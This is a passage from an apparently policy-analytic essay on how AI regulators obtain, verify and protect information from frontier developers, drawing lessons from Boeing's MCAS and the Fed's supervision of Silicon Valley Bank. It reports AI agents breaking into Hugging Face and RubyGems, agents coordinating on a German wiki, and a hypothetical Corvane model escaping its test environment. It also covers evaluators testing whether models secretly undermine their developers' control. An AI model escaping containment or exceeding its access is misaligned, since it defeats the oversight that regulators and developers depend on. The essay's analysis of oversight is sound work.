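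Charnock and colleagues also say that if significant changes require frequent reports, companies may rush the reports or fill them in badly. They cite METR's warning that pressure to publish facts about internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Confidential disclosure reduces that pressure, though a company may still fear how the regulator will interpret the findings.

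### Who has time to ask, and to read

The AI Office had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The first requests went to more than 30 companies. If the unit had to handle them all, each member would have about one company to follow, in addition to evaluating models. Benifei says the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks.

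Officials can send the same letter to 30 companies almost as easily as to one, but reading the answers takes far longer. A badly aimed request can also produce more material than anyone can use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An official who demanded every log from every test would need many more engineers or software to search the files.

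Supporters of requests can fairly reply that standing reports would overwhelm such a small office even faster. Előd Takáts modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), an economics paper on the reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions. If the fine for missing a suspicious transaction is high, banks protect themselves by reporting barely suspicious ones, and investigators can no longer tell which ones matter. AI developers could react the same way to a vague duty to report every near miss. The German wiki alone could count as one incident or several thousand, depending on whether the law defined an incident as the whole episode, each agent or each edit.

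The concern about overload is weaker for short reports from a few companies. If ten developers each sent a summary every quarter, the AI Office would receive 40 a year, which 36 people could easily read. Model reports are much longer, but companies release top models only a few times a year. Overload is mainly a risk when the threshold for reporting incidents is low, and lawmakers could limit it by asking for only a few lines on each near miss.

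A second reply is that regulators do not have to think of every question themselves, because complaints, press reports and employees who come forward can alert them to problems. After the researchers published their findings on RubyGems, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the attack even though the company had filed no report. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. By then the main incidents had been public for weeks.

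Outside sources revealed some of the most important facts in 2026, but late and partly by luck. Neither the AI Office nor OpenAI's monitoring caught the use of the German wiki. The researchers who caught it could study it because the agents had written on a public website. They then recognised similar habits in the RubyGems packages. The Commission's scientific panel has since raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

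## Whether the answers can be checked

A regulator that asks the right question still has to decide whether to believe the developer's reply. The developer chooses which files to send and usually writes the accompanying explanation. A reply can mislead officials even if nobody lied, because someone overlooked a log or the company changed the model after an engineer described it.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, and nothing suggests that the company left the gaps on purpose. But officials who were sent the first set, with no chance to investigate on site,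 might have mistaken it for the whole record.

### How Boeing misled the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing's description of flight-control software in the 737 MAX. The program, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

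Boeing deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. It first told the group that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Its engineers then extended the program to low speeds, such as those just after take-off. One of Boeing's technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator in November 2016 and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct the statement. The FAA group left MCAS out of its training report, so airlines' manuals did not explain it. MCAS played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

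Boeing's account was out of date before anyone knowingly misled the FAA. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff who certify aircraft as safe to fly that MCAS now operated at low speeds. That information would have exposed the error, but those staff worked in a different office from the one that received Boeing's account. The AI Office could make the same mistake if one team reads a company's model report, another handles its incident notices, and nobody compares them.

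The agreement cost Boeing more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted the pilot who had written the message, the only employee prosecutors charged. The agreement left Boeing to report on its own compliance, without an independent monitor. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that the company had broken the agreement, and prosecutors then negotiated a guilty plea that included a monitor. A judge rejected the deal, partly because it gave the court too little say in choosing and supervising the monitor. In 2025 the department settled for a compliance consultant hired by Boeing, and the judge reluctantly dismissed the case.

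### Ways to check, and what each can miss

The easiest check is for officials to ask the developer to explain contradictions in its documents, or to compare its answers with records it does not control. If Corvane, the invented company whose model escaped from a test, says that the model read files on one outside machine, that machine's owner may have logs that confirm or refute this. A lawsuit can also supply a figure for comparison. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A regulator that had asked OpenAI for a list of such incidents could check whether the totals match. Comparing documents will not, however, reveal an event that nobody recorded.

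In an interview, an employee may mention a log or a message that officials did not know to request. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, gives this as a reason to let evaluators talk to staff. Interviews are also the best way to find out who knew about a problem and when. But they depend on memory, and employees may say little if a company lawyer is in the room.

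Auditors can choose their own sample of records instead of relying on the developer's selection. They could take twenty changes to Corvane's training code at random and look for evidence that an expert reviewed each one, as the company claims. But auditors only check whether the company met the audit's criteria. If Corvane promises in its safety framework only to "consider" stronger isolation for tests, an auditor who finds the minutes of a meeting about it will have to report that the company complied.

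The quantity of material is another difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They called the agents' judgement "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong or left out key details.

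Testers who can send prompts to a model through an interface don't have to rely on the developer's account of what it can do. If they get it to write a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it can't. For example, if a model tries to break out of its test environment once in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer may have run the model millions of times during training, so the developer's logs are more likely than the tester's results to contain evidence of such an attempt.

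The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model that its staff use. Apollo wants to do the deeper evaluations it recommends, but its reasoning holds up without relying on its word.

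Testers who have a model's weights can do more than send it prompts. Stephen Casper and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers can retrain a copy of the model to see whether it still has an ability it refuses to use. They can also calculate, rather than guess, which inputs are most likely to get past its safeguards. The paper adds that auditors need what it calls outside-the-box information, such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results, to know where to look.

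Inspecting weights and code is the strongest check on a claim about the model, but it helps little with a claim about the company. A regulator can't tell from Corvane's weights whether the head of safety knew about the escape on 5 March, so an interview or an email is better evidence.

### The EU's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The procedure is in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since 10 August 2026, the date given in European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It works roughly as follows:

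1. The AI Office needs one of two grounds. Either the information it obtained through Article 91 requests is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
2. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the company's internal tests and safeguards.
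3. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the tools, the parts of the model, the conditions and the deadline for access. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that the company cannot slow the tests to a crawl.
4. The provider gives access without undue delay, and without technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.
5. Officials carry out the evaluation, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.

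Access can include the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to change the model's internal state while it is answering. The regulation allows for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and access can go beyond that. It still has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about one safeguard would hardly justify a demand for full access.

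The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would record what evaluators do, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If Corvane could read the officials' prompts, it could work out what they suspected and train the model to pass those particular tests. Turning off logs would also make it harder to trace an intruder who had stolen an evaluator's password. The quoted wording allows a compromise, such as logs that only the Commission can read.

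Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the provider or one of its competitors over at least the past 12 months. Experts declare their interests and must remain independent throughout. A provider can object that an expert fails the criteria but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails them.

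The Commission normally finds experts through an open call, which it can use to keep a standing list. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure. The independence rule could considerably reduce the number of eligible experts, because those with the most experience examining frontier models tend to have agreements with the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but has no provision disqualifying experts who hold them. Whether the Commission can use an organisation like METR will depend on how strictly officials interpret this requirement.

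As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not used Article 92 by early December 2026. The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA tested Mythos 5 on terms negotiated with Anthropic. The implementing regulation also gives officials no right to interview staff, so they could examine Corvane's model as closely as its own engineers do but would have no power to question the engineer who found the escape.

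### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have voluntarily offered something similar. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported that by early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential material rather than approve whole reports.

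Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them.

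Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators look into a narrow question and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review.

The results of an earlier METR project at Anthropic, published on 5 November, show how much an outsider with good access can add. Over about 11 weeks, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*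 (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. If Brinsa is right, the public sentence was defensible but conveyed more certainty than the company's own analysts had.

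Readers cannot check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder, but argued in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would help competitors go faster and so increase the risk. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator.

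OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
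- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's terms for Transluce are stricter than Anthropic's terms for METR. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. But it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

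Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. But under the terms quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to the NPR story, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Von Arx complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

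Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since one of the assessors says the same about its own access. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The programme may well uncover important problems, but a government could not safely treat it as a check on OpenAI's official answers, because OpenAI decides where the assessors may look.

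### Who chooses the auditor, and who reads the full report

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and examines its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

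The law gives the auditor good access and some protection from pressure. Developers must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents they have published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer still picks the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to write a mild report.

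Illinois officials may never see the full report, because the law does not clearly let them see what the developer removed. DLA Piper and Morrison Foerster both say that the developer sends the state a redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right to the original. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead says that the state gets a copy on request, but does not specify which version. The developer must keep the original for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

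California's legislators have considered two other designs. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify the safety of AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would give companies a reason to seek an inspection, but also to shop for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, would have had AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them, but it would not have required developers to hire one. As of July 2026, California still required no independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The idea of licensed private inspectors also appears in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act.

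British financial regulators have an older and simpler solution. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can order a report on a bank or insurer from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator either appoints the reviewer or approves one the company proposes. Either way, the company pays and the regulator receives the report. The Financial Conduct Authority typically orders dozens of these reviews a year.

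| Check | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| UK skilled-person review | The regulator, or the company with its approval | The company | The regulator |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
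| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, including a safety committee of its foundation's board |

A skilled-person review would fit well with an on-request duty. Officials who doubted Corvane's answer about its test logs could order a review of that one question, without needing their own engineers or waiting for an annual audit. The AI Office's model evaluation unit has only a few dozen people, so access to outside reviewers could help it more than further formal powers. Reviewers would still hope for other business from AI companies, as consultants do from banks, but they would have to satisfy the regulator to be chosen again.

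Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models and the access it depends on. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators back influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. An investigator appointed by a regulator would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

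Anthropic's other arrangement has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they do significant other business with.

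According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can act on what they find. The bank also cannot remove them.

### Employees who contradict the official answer

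An employee may know that the company's reply to a regulator is false long before an auditor could discover it. The 2016 message about MCAS was in Boeing's files, but the FAA did not receive it until October 2019, after both crashes. An employee who had read it could have told the agency three years earlier.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. They can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. Illinois adopted similar protections, but New York's final law has none. Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who made a report and quarterly summaries for directors. Employees there can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

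The EU's AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The EU's general law against retaliation has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Legal protection may not persuade people to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk and worried about searches of their personal phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would also make staff less open in interviews with officials.

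A whistleblower sees only part of a company and can misunderstand it, so officials need to confirm a tip with documents while protecting its source. If an employee told the regulator about one message concerning Corvane's escape, and officials demanded that message by date and author, the company could probably work out who the source was. Officials could get the same evidence by requesting every message about the test from that week, which would reveal less about the source.

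## Keeping the information confidential and the regulator accountable

A regulator that demands the logs of Corvane's escaped model has to keep them safe but also let outsiders judge how it used them.

### Trade secrets, attack details and embarrassment

Companies ask for confidentiality for three reasons, and one document may involve all three. Suppose Corvane's file on the escape describes a new training method, lists the commands the model used to get out, and includes a message in which a manager dismisses an engineer's warning about the server.

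The training method is a trade secret that Corvane paid to develop, and competitors who read about it could copy it for free. The risk of copying is a good reason to keep the method from the public but a poor reason to keep it from the regulator, because the regulator does not sell models.

The commands could help an attacker. The people harmed would mostly be outside Corvane, so there is still reason to keep the commands secret even if Corvane is happy to publish them. Officials still need to know enough to judge whether Corvane has fixed the weakness. A few of them could read the commands at Corvane's offices, while their colleagues work from a general description.

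The manager's message is only embarrassing. Competitors and attackers couldn't use it, and it may be what the regulator most needs. The Frontier Model Forum makes the best argument for keeping it from the public, which is that staff who expect exposure will write and share less. This may justify removing names or delaying publication, and Corvane should be able to answer an accusation before officials publish it. But none of this justifies withholding the message from the regulator.

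Companies have an incentive to describe embarrassing material as a trade secret, because the law protects trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can also interfere with the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming a system's basic functions as proprietary.

### What EU law protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect confidentiality. The version reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, which predates the amendments of July 2026, protects intellectual property and trade secrets (including source code), inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. It doesn't list embarrassment as a reason for confidentiality, though a company might try to claim that embarrassing information is "confidential business information".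 The EU's Trade Secrets Directive provides exceptions to the protection for trade secrets, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Regulation 1049/2001 also gives any EU citizen or resident a general right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those written by companies. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

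A journalist could therefore ask for the AI Office's August letters to OpenAI, but would probably not get them while officials were still investigating. EU courts let the Commission presume that its files in merger and cartel cases are confidential, without examining each document, and it may claim the same presumption for AI files. The wait could be long because the Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The journalist could challenge a refusal in court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies.

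### How companies claim confidentiality in EU proceedings

The European Commission's implementing regulation has more detailed rules, but these apply only after the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Under Article 9, a claim of confidentiality works like this:

1. The Commission may ask a company to mark the passages it considers confidential and to justify each claim by a deadline.
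2. It may also require a redacted copy, with a short description of each missing passage that others can read.
3. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

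If officials use these powers, Corvane cannot just mark 400 pages "confidential". It would have to explain why the manager's message is a business secret, which would be difficult. The rules let officials decide whether to ask for this explanation.

Article 8 covers access to documents by the company under investigation. If the Commission accuses Corvane on the basis of a competitor's documents, Corvane needs to see them to defend itself. After receiving the preliminary findings, it can get copies of the documents cited in them, with the competitor's business secrets removed.

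A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom Corvane names in advance, can normally read the documents without redactions. They may have to do so at the Commission's premises, and they cannot tell Corvane what they read. If one of them takes a job with Corvane or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help Corvane's defence.

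A company that volunteers documents for such proceedings counts as having agreed to this access, so it gains no extra secrecy by doing so. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so Corvane's lawyers could read a competitor's technical secrets but not a memo that might show how long the AI Office had ignored a warning.

### What American law protects

Anyone can request records from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. The Supreme Court redefined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store in the country received in food stamps.

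Before that ruling, courts treated compulsory and voluntary information differently. An agency could generally withhold information that it had required from a company only if release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future. If the company had volunteered the information, the agency could withhold it as long as the company did not normally publish it. In the 1992 case that established this second rule, an industry body had given the nuclear regulator reports on safety incidents at nuclear power plants.

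The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test and refused to define "confidential" differently for information submitted voluntarily and information submitted under compulsion. According to the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required. The ruling weakens one argument for voluntary sharing, because a developer that volunteers its test results no longer gets better protection under Exemption 4 than one required by statute to report them.

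The new test also makes embarrassing facts easier to hide. Corvane would only have to show that the manager's message was commercial information the company kept private, not that it could help a competitor. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm from release before they withhold information, but courts have disagreed about what this means for commercial information.

Agencies can limit the problem by announcing in advance what they will publish. The Justice Department advises that information submitted after such a notice is not confidential. An incident form could state, for example, that the agency will publish the date, the type of incident and the number of people affected.

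The federal exemptions fit attack details less well. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy relied on did not cover safety maps of stored explosives. To withhold a description of a jailbreak, an agency might have to classify it or argue that it is commercial information, unless Congress creates a specific exemption.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk, and reports from employees from the state's public records law, so an incident report stays confidential even if it contains no trade secrets or dangerous details. But starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York agencies can withhold information under the state's general records law if it is commercial and its release would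 substantially injure a company's competitive position, or if it could endanger someone's life or safety.

### What the Federal Reserve knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Confidentiality can also hide a regulator's own mistakes. American bank supervisors normally keep their ratings and examination letters secret, partly because bad news could make customers rush to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve made an exception after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, it published a review of its own supervision, along with more than two dozen confidential documents (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the Board thought release was in the public interest because the events were so exceptional.

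SVB had grown quickly by taking deposits from technology companies. Most of the money was above the limit for deposit insurance, and the bank had invested much of it in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision shows what officials found and how they responded:

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | No serious problem | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, "strong" |
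| November 2021 | Weak liquidity planning, including stress tests and the emergency funding plan | Issued six findings for the bank to fix |
| May 2022 | Ineffective board, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| August 2022 | Evidence from the earlier examinations justified lower ratings | Downgraded the bank overall, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory; planned an enforcement memorandum |
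| November 2022 | Flaws in how the bank modelled interest-rate risk | Issued one finding |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the bank's bonds had lost value | Sent a memo to senior officials |
| March 2023 | The bank failed | The enforcement memorandum was still a draft |

Supervisors had considered a downgrade in late 2021 but decided they lacked the evidence, because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The Federal Reserve Board, which checks the work of its regional banks, rated the San Francisco supervisors "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and those ratings were also secret.

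The published documents let outsiders challenge the Fed's account. The Fed concluded that supervisors had not been forceful enough. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness used the same material to argue that supervisors had been "plenty assertive – just not about the risks that were SVB's undoing". The list of problems still unresolved when the bank failed gives this argument some support. Seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while almost twice as many concerned computer systems and data.

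A later review was harder to check because the Fed's Michelle Bowman announced its preliminary findings in September 2026 without releasing the full report, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). In October 2023, when she was a Fed governor, Bowman had complained that the internal reviews had not reached consistent conclusions (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). After she became head of supervision, the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling. It found that staff knew or should have known about the serious weaknesses by March 2022, and blamed a culture of risk aversion and confusion over who could make decisions. Unlike the first review, Starling's did not blame the looser banking rules of 2018.

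Senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), writing that the firm appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the former Fed official who had designed the looser rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the findings seemed to "rewrite history". Whether or not the criticism is fair, letting an agency pick its own reviewer raises the same doubts about independence as letting a developer pick its own auditor.

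### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Federal Reserve had much better access to Silicon Valley Bank than the AI Office has to any developer. By December 2022 it had 15 full-time staff on that one bank, with regular meetings and internal reports, but they still acted too slowly. An AI regulator with many test results could also act too slowly, and outsiders might never find out. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins in July 2026, but the public record does not show what officials did with the notices before sending formal requests in August.

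The case does not show that publicity would have saved the bank. SVB's published accounts already disclosed large losses on its bonds, yet the run began only in March 2023. Publishing the supervisors' ratings in 2022 might only have caused the run sooner.

An AI developer could lose customers or investors after a critical assessment, but it would not usually collapse within days, as a bank might. The case for keeping the regulator's conclusions secret is therefore weaker than in banking.

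However, publishing the underlying files afterwards is riskier for AI, because a jailbreak described in them may still work on models that people use. SVB's examination letters could do little damage once the bank had failed. A review of the regulator is also less certain to happen. A bank failure is obvious, and if it costs the deposit insurance fund enough, American law requires the regulator's inspector general to investigate. The AI Act has no such automatic review, and an AI regulator that ignores a near miss may never face an event that exposes its mistake.

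### Checking the regulator without publishing everything

A regulator could publish a short summary when it finishes with a request, naming the company, the subject and the result. For Corvane, the summary could mention the ignored warning without revealing the commands. But an agency has little reason to describe its own delays. Removing company names hides their identities less effectively than it does in banking, because readers could often guess which of a few frontier developers had reported an incident.

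Delayed publication would give a fuller picture. Many commercial secrets lose value as newer models replace old ones, so a delay of two or three years might satisfy most companies. Details of an attack should stay secret for as long as it works on any model in use, even after the delay has passed. Publication after several years comes too late to correct a mistake while it is happening, but officials who expect it have a reason to respond to warnings sooner.

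Legislators could intervene earlier if officials briefed them in confidence. The European Parliament and the Commission have had an agreement on sharing confidential information since 2010, and SB 53 allows California officials to pass incident reports to the legislature. But legislators cannot tell voters what they learn in confidence, and few could judge from a test log whether the regulator should have acted.

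Outside experts with security clearance are better placed to make that judgement, provided they can read the regulator's file as well as the company's. They would need to see when a warning arrived, who read it and what happened next. The dispute over Starling suggests that a legislature or an independent body should appoint these experts. The EU's scientific panel has relevant expertise, but it advises the AI Office and can prompt the Office's investigations, so it would partly be reviewing its own work. The European Ombudsman can inspect Commission files and is more independent, but is not an AI specialist.

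Statistics on requests would be easy to publish and reveal almost no secrets, though counting requests alone could mislead. The Fed issued SVB 54 findings from 2019 onwards, which might have looked like diligence. Figures on how long problems stayed open and how long officials took to act on a warning would be more useful. For SVB, they would have shown that findings from 2019 and 2020 were still unresolved in 2023. The Fed now requires monthly reports through which examiners can take concerns directly to senior supervisors, according to NBC Palm Springs. This may speed up decisions, but it does not let outsiders see whether it has.

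### Theft from the regulator and sharing abroad

Hackers have stolen companies' documents from regulators before. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said part of the material had been altered. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, reported that intruders had accessed staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances.

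The safest approach for an AI regulator is to copy as little as possible. Officials can read the most sensitive files at the developer's offices, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission test a model on the provider's computers instead of taking the weights away. The Commission must assess outside experts' security before appointing them for such tests, and it can dismiss them if they fail to protect what they see.

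The duty to delete data reduces the damage from a theft but makes it harder to hold the regulator to account. The Fed's reviewers could reconstruct six years of supervision because the records still existed. If the AI Office deletes a developer's logs after closing a case, a later reviewer may be unable to tell what the office knew. One solution is for the developer to keep the original logs while the regulator keeps its own analysis, a record of who read the logs, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to them.

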